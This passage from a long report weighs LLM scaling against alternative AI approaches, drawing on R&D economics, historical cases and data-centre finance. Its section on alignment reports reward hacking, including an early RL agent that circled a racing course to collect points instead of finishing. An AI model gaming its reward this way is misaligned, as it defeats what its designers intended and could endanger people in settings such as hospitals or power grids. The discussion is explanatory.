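| Microsoft | Mainly scaling | $118 billion in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Mainly scaling | $91 billion in 2025 |
| Meta | Mainly scaling | $72 billion in 2025 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | RL without human data | $1.1 billion raised |
| AMI Labs | World models (JEPA) | $1.03 billion raised |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion raised |
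| Odyssey | World models | $310 million raised |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic | $13.5 million raised |

The four large companies spent about $412 billion, roughly 120 times the $3.45 billion that the startups raised. The gap has probably widened, since companies and analysts forecast in early 2026 that capital spending would be about $650 billion that year.

The comparison is rough. Much of the data-centre capacity serves customers rather than research, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Data centres can also run any approach that uses the same chips, and Ineffable will train its system in Google's data centres. A startup may spread the money from one funding round over several years, and much of it will go to staff and compute.

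The large companies also fund alternatives. Meta paid for V-JEPA 2 and later hired Tim Brooks, who had led Google DeepMind's work on world simulation. Microsoft is developing models that generate video games in real time. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. The startups' half of the table does not include any of this work. A better comparison would show how much research compute each company gives to each approach, but companies do not publish those figures.

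Chip makers and cloud companies have backed several of the startups too. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD put money into Odyssey, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). AMD has agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. World Labs (2026) wrote that it was selling because it needed to scale its efforts and get "closer to the hardware".

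Scaling could itself lead to a better approach, if it makes LLMs good enough at research to invent one. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, considers this possible but unlikely soon, because the models would have to go beyond the ideas they were built on. If he is wrong, some of the money spent on scaling will also have paid for an alternative to it.

### Which approaches are easier to align

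Marblestone also warns that some alternatives could be harder to align, or make behave as people intend. A model pretrained on human text absorbs an approximation of human values, which he described to Transformer as "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learns only from its own experience lacks that starting point and learns whatever earns the reward, even though the reward may not capture what its designers wanted.

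In an early OpenAI experiment, an RL agent controlled a boat in a racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found it could score more by circling and collecting points than by finishing the race. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a system that ran a hospital or a power grid. Marblestone thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by first commercialising models trained on human text.

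His argument applies most strongly to Ineffable's plan to use no human data. It rests on a judgement about likely behaviour rather than a comparison between systems of equal ability. The advantage of LLMs may also be shrinking, because developers now train them with much more RL, which can reward the same kind of shortcut. Pretraining still gives them a human starting point, but each further round of RL can move them away from it.

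A planner that uses a world model, like V-JEPA 2, has an explicit goal, so its designers could add a penalty for outcomes they want it to avoid, such as hitting a person. But the penalty would work only if the model's compressed description kept the relevant detail, and JEPA reduces computation by discarding detail. People also can't read the model's predictions directly because they are lists of numbers, whereas a reasoning model writes at least some of its reasoning in words.

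Symbolic systems could be easier to inspect than LLMs. A person can read every program AlexNot finds and check its rule before using it. This advantage is smaller in hybrid systems, because a person can't tell from reading a rule why the neural network proposed it.

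## When it pays to spread research money

The alternatives to LLMs have achieved less so far and receive a small fraction of the money. They may still deserve more, because it can make sense to fund an approach that will probably fail. Whether they do depends on how much an extra dollar spent on them would raise the chance that at least one approach succeeds. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with examples from weapons and chemistry.

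### Several designs at once

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. Nelson wrote the paper at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design proves good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds n prototypes at once and continues with the best, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

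10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
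| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

The second prototype pays for itself even if time has no monetary value. It costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average by cutting the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%.

The last row shows Scherer's correction to Nelson, who had left out the option of building one prototype, testing it, and starting a second only if the first is poor. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest. Building two prototypes at once is better than building them in sequence only if a month's delay costs more than about $0.5 million. The main reason to pursue approaches at the same time is therefore speed, and a funder in no hurry can try them one at a time.

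Speed mattered enormously in building the atomic bomb. In 1942 the American authorities backed five ways of producing the material for it, each at an expected cost of about $100 million, and they took four into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but engineers could not get it to work, and the authorities cancelled its production plant eleven months later. If they had backed only the centrifuge, they would have had to start again in the middle of the war.

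### Which option to try first

A funder who cannot afford to try every approach at once has to choose what order to try them in. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a company with two possible cheaper ways to make a product, of which it needs only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing.

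At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3) than with alpha (55.9). If it starts with alpha and saves 100, omega is no longer worth trying, so the company never finds out whether omega would have saved 240. If it starts with omega and omega fails, it can still develop alpha.

Weitzman proved that the best plan is to give each option a score, called its reservation price, and to try the highest first. For an option that costs c and pays R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, the score without interest is

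R − c/p

Suppose two projects each cost 10. One has a 50% chance of paying 100, and the other has a 10% chance of paying 500. Both have an expected gain of 40, but the first has a score of 80 and the second has a score of 400, so the riskier project should come first.

This argument for long shots is weaker in AI than it may seem, because it depends on the long shot having a larger reward. If every approach would lead to the same AGI, the reward R is the same for all of them, and the best order starts with the approach that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Supporters of an unlikely approach then have to show that it is cheap or that it would produce something more valuable than scaled-up LLMs would.

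Weitzman also assumed that no project pays anything until the search is over. He conceded that a modest project might be worth developing first if it earned money during the search, even if it was unlikely to be the final choice. LLMs already earn revenue, which is a reason to develop them early even for someone who expects another approach to prove better.

### Dividing the researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) applied the question to a whole scientific community instead of one company. In his example, chemists have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that the first is more promising, so each chemist sensibly uses it. But only the second can succeed, so they still haven't found the structure.

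Kitcher, a philosopher of science, wrote the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers as p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly the method responds to more researchers. If at most one of the two methods can work and both have the same k, the best number to assign to the favourite out of N researchers is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k

With 100 researchers, a k of 1/30 and a favourite four times as promising as its rival, the formula assigns about 71 researchers to the favourite and 29 to the rival. The whole community should work on the favourite only if ln(p₁/p₂) is at least kN, which happens when the rival is hopeless, the community is small or both methods respond slowly to added researchers.

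Kitcher uses continental drift as a historical example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up. Priestley was wrong, but the community lost little by letting a few people keep pursuing the old theory.

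### A budget of 100

In an invented example, a funder has 100 units of money to divide between scaling and one alternative. Scaling succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−x/30)) if it receives x units, and the alternative succeeds with probability 0.15(1 − e^(−y/5)) if it receives y units. The two outcomes are independent.

| Units for the alternative | Scaling succeeds | Alternative succeeds | At least one succeeds |
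|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.579 | 0 | 0.579 |
| 10 | 0.570 | 0.130 | 0.626 |
| 13 | 0.567 | 0.139 | 0.627 |
| 30 | 0.542 | 0.150 | 0.610 |
| 50 | 0.487 | 0.150 | 0.564 |

Moving 10 units of funding from scaling to the alternative lowers scaling's chance of success by less than one percentage point, because the last units spent on scaling add almost nothing. The first unit spent on the alternative raises the overall chance of success about 18 times as much as the last unit spent on scaling. But the best amount to spend on the alternative is only 13 units, and an even split is worse than spending everything on scaling.

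The result depends on how steep the returns are. If the 5 in the alternative's formula were instead more than about 89, the alternative's returns would rise so slowly that the first unit spent on it would add less than the last unit spent on scaling, and the funder should put all the money into scaling.

Now suppose the alternative achieves nothing with less than 50 units and has a 0.15 chance of success from there on. A grant of 10 units is wasted, and an even split gives 0.564, against 0.579 for scaling alone. Concentrating the money on scaling is better whenever the alternative needs a minimum of more than about 45 units. This matters in AI because some methods, like the transformer, show their advantage only in large training runs. For such an approach, many small grants could be the worst policy, since they cost money and also produce failures that seem to discredit the idea.

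Correlation between failures matters just as much. Under the original formulas, moving 10 units to the alternative pays if the alternative has at least a 2% chance of succeeding when scaling fails. That chance is 13% if the outcomes are independent. If the alternative could succeed only where scaling also succeeded, it would add nothing, and the overall chance of success would drop to 0.570. If it could succeed only where scaling failed, the overall chance would rise to 0.700.

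A funder should ask what would make scaling fail, and whether the same problem would stop an alternative approach. World models, for example, are a hedge against a shortage of text, but a shortage of chips would hold them back too.

In the example so far, a success is equally good whenever it comes. In a race, taking 10 units from scaling may delay its success and let a rival win. If the delay affects both approaches equally, moving the money is still worthwhile as long as it cuts the chance of arriving first by less than about 8%. A 50% chance, for example, could fall to about 46%. A company in a close race can therefore have good reason to concentrate its spending. Its government may still want someone else to fund the alternative, because the country gains whichever of its companies succeeds.

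### What competition does by itself

Such calculations describe what a single funder should do, but no single funder controls AI research. Kitcher asked what happens when researchers care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, each person using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a researcher's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. A researcher can therefore have a better chance of winning with a neglected method than with a crowded favourite.

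Researchers motivated only by prizes can divide their effort almost as well as an ideal plan would. In the invented example, with Kitcher's assumption that at most one approach can work, the best plan puts 16 units on the alternative, and prize-seekers would put about 21 there. The overall chance of success would be 0.707 under the best plan, 0.705 with prize-seekers, and 0.579 with no spreading.

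Researchers choosing individually don't spread out when an approach needs a critical mass. Suppose the alternative needs at least 20 units. Moving 20 would raise the overall chance of success from 0.579 to 0.708, but a researcher who moves alone has no chance of winning, so everyone stays. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. Venture capital can also move a group, as it did for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, though nobody knows whether they raised enough to reach the minimum for their approaches.

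Competition can also produce too much research of the same kind. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms duplicate more than they should. Having five companies train similar LLMs offers some protection against bad management at any one of them, but none against a flaw in their shared approach.

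Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, explained in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) why profit-seeking firms may neglect technologies that don't yet have a market. Others may improve on an early version before its inventor can sell it. Suppose the market is ten years away and each year there is a 20% chance that a better version replaces the invention. The inventor then has an 11% chance of still owning the leading version when customers arrive. Society keeps the whole benefit because later versions build on the first, but the inventor can expect only about a ninth of it.

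In Acemoglu's model, markets invest too little in alternative approaches, and researchers who work on what interests them rather than what is most profitable partly correct this. Several of the people behind today's alternatives, including Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, held their views long before investors showed much interest.

### Lock-in

A technology can also stay ahead because it is already ahead. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each buyer's preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier adoption adds one point to a technology's value. Early on, everyone buys their favourite. If A gets more than 10 adopters ahead, every buyer from then on chooses A, including those who prefer B.

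Each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, like a coin toss. With these figures, one technology takes over after 121 buyers on average, and nobody can predict which. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that the winner is not necessarily the more efficient technology and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. Buyers who expect a technology to win have a further reason to choose it, which can make the problem worse.

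LLMs improve as more people adopt them. The revenue funds better chips and software, and their use trains engineers who then look for jobs working on LLMs. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a newer feedback loop, in which AI systems that write software reinforce companies' existing tools and practices because they work best with them.

Economists who doubt that lock-in is common apply a stricter test. According to an encyclopedia entry published by FindLaw, lock-in is a failure only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. LLMs do not meet that test because no known alternative does their work better. A better approach may still exist, undiscovered because nobody has looked hard enough. That possibility is a reason to search, but lock-in is not evidence that the search would find anything.

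### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available computers and software, whether or not they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation, the standard way to train them, dates from 1963 by her account, and researchers reinvented it twice. Convolutional networks, which later transformed computer vision, existed by the 1980s, but most researchers did not take deep networks seriously until three decades later.

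Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. A neural network needs a vast number of multiplications at the same time, but a conventional processor runs instructions largely one after another. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built for video games, happened to be able to do many multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

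Chip makers have since designed their products around neural networks, which could put the next unusual idea at the same disadvantage. Capsule networks, which were meant to help computer vision systems recognize rotated objects, ran reasonably well on conventional processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and few companies will spend that on an idea without customers.

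She admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies her argument to the transformer, also accepts that a good fit with GPUs does not prove that other designs were better. Her argument also fits some of today's alternatives better than others. Spiking networks need special chips to save much energy, so the lottery may be holding them back. World models and Ineffable's reinforcement learning run on the same chips as LLMs, and the money spent on scaling has made those chips faster and more plentiful.

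### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the usual example used to warn against concentrating research money on one approach. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982 to build computers that would reason with knowledge. The project used logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them. *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page from the museum of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ), puts the cost at about ¥54 billion over 11 years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts that to $417 million.

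The FGCS project built five models of parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged that its economic impact was "probably close to zero" when it ended, but he expected the impact to become enormous in time. It did not, because the AI industry grew up around neural networks, for which, according to Hooker, the project's machines were poorly suited.

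The project's defenders say critics judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that the goal was basic research for the international community, never industrial competitiveness. A New York Times report from June 1992, which Watkins reproduces, credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that the project spread knowledge effectively but doubted that it could serve as a model for later ones.

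The Fifth Generation Computer project is also a less clear case of concentration than it appears. It put nearly all of its own money into one approach, but its yearly spending was less than 1% of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development, according to the online encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*. For Japan as a whole, the project was a small side bet that failed, as most side bets do.

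Its more useful lesson is about hardware. The ministry paid for machines designed around logic programming, and when that approach lost favour, the machines had little other use. Developers who buy GPUs for LLMs face less of this risk because they could use the same chips for most rival approaches.

### Canada's neural networks

People who favour spreading research money often cite Canada. Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), when most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods. In 2004, when neural networks were again out of favour, CIFAR began a programme under Hinton that included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The programme paid for little more than a small group of researchers and their meetings.

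In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per picture. Theirs failed on 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years, and that change led to today's LLMs.

The Canadian case fits the theory well. A few people could keep the approach going, they disagreed with the majority about why AI was stuck, and the money would have made almost no difference to mainstream research. But Canada did not produce the result alone. The winning network ran on two GPUs, whose development had been funded by sales to gamers, and it learned from photographs that researchers in the United States had collected. LeCun had done much of his work at Bell Labs in New Jersey. The year after the network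 won, Google bought Hinton's company, so much of the commercial benefit went abroad.

The history of neural networks is also a poor guide to how much money today's alternatives need. Researchers could keep working on neural networks with little money until better chips arrived. But a company that wants to test whether world models improve with scale needs a great deal of video and compute now, and a programme the size of CIFAR's would not cover the cost.

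### Choosing cases after the fact

Writers on research policy know both stories because they ended well. Programmes that were out of favour in 1987 and stayed that way get little attention. Scherer found no systematic evidence even on how widely organisations pursue parallel approaches, and collecting it would be a first step towards counting how often doing so pays.

The lesson changes with a slightly different choice of cases. After the Fifth Generation project, the Japanese ministry began a neural-network project in the 1990s with similar funding, according to *Fifth Generation Computer*. This was about two decades before neural networks succeeded, and the project had far more money than CIFAR's programme, but the breakthrough still came from Toronto.

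A fair test would compare the total cost of all the minority approaches that funders supported at a given time with their total return. Suppose each programme costs 1 unit and a success returns 100. The funder gets back five times the money if one programme in 20 succeeds but loses half of it if one in 200 does, and Canada's success is compatible with either rate.

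## Whether the money is being wasted

The sceptical argument relies on the assumption that most of the money spent on scaling is lost if scaling falls short. People who call the spending a waste may mean that investors will get back less than they put in, that society would have gained more by using the same chips, electricity and engineers for something else, or that the data centres will become useless if LLMs stop improving. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a company that sells AI below cost loses its investors' money, but its customers benefit.

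By December 2026, AI companies' revenue was growing fast but did not yet justify the cost of the build-out, and the measured effect on the wider economy was small. The equipment is unlikely to become useless, because other approaches can run on it. But most of it will be out of date within a few years, so any new use would have to start soon.

### What a data centre has to earn

To break even, the owner of a data centre needs enough revenue each year to pay the running costs and repay part of the purchase price with interest. For equipment that costs K and lasts n years, at an interest rate of r, the yearly repayment is

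K × r/(1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Epoch AI estimates that a typical large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware, and most of the rest is for the building, land and electrical equipment. The calculation here uses an assumed interest rate of 8%, a 15-year life for everything except the hardware, and running costs of $1 billion a year, more than half of which is for electricity. If the hardware lasts five years, the owner of a one-gigawatt site needs $7.5 billion a year to pay for the hardware with interest, $1.6 billion to pay for the rest and $1 billion to run the site, or about $10.1 billion in all.

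| Life of the hardware | Yearly repayment on the hardware | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $16.8 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Three years | $11.6 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Five years | $7.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Seven years | $5.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

A more detailed Epoch AI model gives somewhat lower figures, with a central estimate of $8.5 billion a year. The estimate rises to $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The purchase price is also uncertain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion per gigawatt from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. If the hardware lasts five years and the split of costs stays the same, those prices would require revenue of about $8 billion to $13.5 billion a year.

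All of these figures are what the site's owner needs to earn. An AI developer that rents the site has to earn more, because it also pays its staff and other costs.

### How long the chips last

Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. If a company depreciates $30 billion of hardware over six years, its reported profit falls by $5 billion a year, compared with $10 billion a year if it uses three years. It spends the same cash either way, but an optimistic estimate of the hardware's life makes the company look more profitable in the early years.

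Large technology companies lengthened their estimates of how long their servers would stay useful between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumed for some servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate again. The investor Michael Burry thinks the equipment's true economic life is two to three years, and calculated that using this figure would cut the big cloud providers' reported earnings by more than $176 billion in total over 2026–2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years because they have seen the chips stay in use that long.

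Both could be right, because a chip can keep working long after it has earned most of its lifetime revenue. Suppose the rent for old chips falls as fast as the price of new computing power, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Hardware that cost $30 billion and lasts five years would then have to earn $12.6 billion in its first year, because by the fifth it would earn only $3.3 billion. It would earn 78% of its total revenue in the first three years. The owner would still keep it running in the fifth year, since $3.3 billion is more than the cost of running the site.

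Rents have not been falling like that recently, and the chip shortage pushed them up in early 2026. That supports the longer estimates for now, but a glut of new chips could quickly push rents back down.

### Revenue so far

Anthropic's revenue was growing fast and, in early 2026, was around $10 billion, roughly what one gigawatt of data center capacity has to earn. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also found that companies producing AI models had grown "extremely fast" and now made up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

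The build-out needs far more than that. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that American spending on data centres and their equipment has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, or about $440 billion a year. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about ten gigawatts a year. If the hardware lasts five years, each year of building at that rate requires about $100 billion of new yearly revenue, so five years of building would require about $500 billion a year. Some of that revenue will not look like AI revenue, because companies such as Meta and Google also use these chips to choose advertisements and improve their own products.

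Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are growing too. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* reports growth of 63% for Google Cloud and 28% for Amazon's cloud business in the first quarter of 2026. This is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because AI developers rent much of their computing power from these companies and pay for part of it with investors' money. If an investor puts $10 billion into a developer that spends it all on cloud services, cloud revenue rises by $10 billion before any customer has paid for AI.

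### Customers' profits

Whether revenue keeps growing depends on what customers get for their money. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in companies and other organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, found that 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6% called the effect significant and put it at 5% of profit or more. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

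A flat share is disappointing after a year in which models improved so much, but it does not measure the size of the gains. A company that credited AI with 1% of its profit last year and 4% this year counts the same both times. Profit is also a poor measure of the benefit to society. If every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs and then cuts prices, their profits may not rise, and the gain goes to their customers.

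In the same survey, about a third of respondents said that their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. This saves those organisations money but takes revenue from software companies, so AI could be useful without adding much to total profits. About 20% of respondents said that the cost of running AI had limited their use of it.

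### Borrowed money

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres with cash from their businesses. In the third quarter of 2025, their capital investment exceeded that cash for the first time, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this a year later for five of the companies, perhaps because it counts different companies or kinds of spending. Either way, further growth depends increasingly on outside money.

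The Bank of England expects the big cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the companies' existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees total just over $4 trillion. This total is not a forecast of losses.

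In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place had become more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that then buys its chips. If demand for AI falls, the chip maker loses both sales and the value of its investment. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to financial stability moderate but found that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

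The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh describes an example of these arrangements, a data centre called Hyperion, in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the site through five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Neither the later rents nor this guarantee appears on its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the big cloud companies have $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion off their balance sheets.

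Van Nieuwerburgh finds that outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power equipment, while technology companies pay for most of the hardware themselves. Hyperion's $30 billion, for example, is far too little to include the chips for its two gigawatts. Such deals are therefore mostly not "20-year loans for five-year chips", as critics sometimes describe them. The lenders' risk is that nobody will want the building. Meta's guarantee moves much of that risk back to Meta, whose shareholders can't see it in the accounts.

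### What the economy has gained

Stanford's AI100 panel concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, and that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in American share prices in 2025. But AI's economic impact did not show up in national statistics or companies' returns (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

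In an often-cited estimate, Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to calculate that the build-out had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. The 0.3% figure is small because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to GDP. The calculation covers only the spending and leaves out anything that AI helps people produce, so it isn't evidence that AI does little good. Furman sees signs of such productivity gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

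Carollo and colleagues also found small effects on productivity so far. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares two measures of productivity for the year to the first quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose by about 2.5%, but the increase was only 0.07% after subtracting the effects of adding equipment and using workers and machines more intensively. A single year of the adjusted measure is unreliable, and companies often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a large effect would be surprising yet.

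Some evidence suggests that AI is displacing other investment. Furman reports that American private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year. The Bank of England thinks that AI's demand for capital may be pushing up global interest rates, which makes it more expensive to build anything else. AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though, and whether society is worse off depends on what the factories and offices that weren't built would have produced.

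### If progress stopped now

If no future model were ever better than today's, developers would have little reason to keep training new ones and could use their training chips to serve customers instead. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips that would free. If half of all AI compute goes to training and research, for example, stopping that work would double the capacity for serving users. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that demand for tokens was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, demand would absorb the extra capacity in less than four months. It would take longer if progress stopped, because some of that growth comes from people finding new uses for better models.

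Some sites would be easier to convert than others. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that developers can put training centres far from cities, wherever power is cheap, but services that must respond immediately work better near their users. Distance would matter less for a coding agent that works for an hour before it answers.

If models stopped improving, existing services would continue and could spread to the many firms that hardly use AI. Developers would save the cost of training, but rivals would catch up with them, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models. This would benefit users at the expense of the companies that had paid for the training.

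The largest losses would fall on projects that depend on growth. Companies have committed to chips they have not yet received and to buildings, like Hyperion, that will open years from now. Share prices would fall too. Using his model, Furman estimates that if the building boom ended and the AI gains in the stock market disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, well short of a recession. He cautions that this is the result of one model, which assumes that a bust would have equal and opposite effects to a boom.

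Much of the equipment could be used for other approaches, since most of them run on the same kinds of chips. The buildings and power connections would suit almost any heavy computing, although newer chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can supply. But if another approach took eight years to become useful, it would need new chips, though it could still use the buildings.

### Railways and optical fibre

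Supporters of the build-out often compare it with earlier booms in which investors lost money but the country kept the infrastructure. By 1894, companies that owned about a quarter of American railway track were bankrupt, but trains still carried freight more cheaply than wagons had. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. New owners bought networks for a fraction of what they cost to build, and the cheap capacity later helped make online video possible.

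The AI boom is larger relative to the economy than the railway and telecoms booms were. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that American railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP between 1865 and 1890, and that investment in telecommunications and fibre averaged 0.8% between 1996 and 2003. In March 2026 he projected that AI investment would average 2.8% a year from 2025 to 2032. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports that a later version of his projection raised this to 3.63%, or $10.3 trillion in total.

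The comparison fails because AI hardware has a much shorter life. Fortune (2026) reports that companies wrote off rail tracks and steel mills over 40 to 45 years, compared with five or six for AI hardware. If demand arrives eight years late, a track with a 40-year life still has 80% of its life left. In the $44 billion data centre, the hardware is worthless by then and the rest has 7 of its 15 years left, so only about 15% of the original investment remains. Users can get cheap computing from bankrupt owners only if they start using it almost at once.

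The short life of chips also has an advantage, because a surplus would shrink within a few years if companies stopped buying more, whereas surplus railway track depressed prices for decades. The build-out will leave behind some things that last longer than chips, including power plants, chip factories, trained engineers and models. A trained model does not wear out, and its owner can run it on newer hardware.

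### Profits and ability

Scaling could deliver the technical gains its backers expect and still lose them money. Suppose the data centre in the example needs $10.1 billion a year in revenue to break even, and competition pushes its revenue down by 40%, to about $6.1 billion. Its owner loses $4 billion a year but keeps it open because running it costs only $1 billion a year. Customers get the same work for $4 billion less, so the money has moved from investors to users without any waste to society. This outcome is quite likely if several companies offer similar models, especially since the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly.

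Investors could also lose money for reasons unrelated to AI. If the interest rate in the example rose from 8% to 12%, the revenue needed would rise from $10.1 billion to $11.4 billion. Interest rates rose in 2026, and the Bank of England attributes part of the increase to energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East.

A loss of confidence could by itself cause a crash in AI investment. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which AI does work that people would otherwise do, so its returns fall more slowly than usual as companies build more of it. The gains go mainly to owners of capital, who save much of what they earn, and their savings make the next round of investment cheaper to fund. High share prices keep this cycle going. If investors come to expect a crash, funding becomes more expensive and companies stop building, so the crash happens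 even though the technology is as good as before.

For these reasons, neither a crash nor profits would settle whether Marcus and other sceptics were right about what LLMs can do. The cause of any losses would be better evidence. If customers cancelled because the models could not do the work, that would support the sceptics. If prices collapsed while people used AI more than ever, that would count against them.

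## Whether concentration gives ground to rivals

A country could recover what it spent on data centres and still lose ground if a rival found a better approach first. Hannas and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the fullest case for this worry in January 2025. They fear that China could be that rival, and that American developers have committed too heavily to LLMs to change course quickly.

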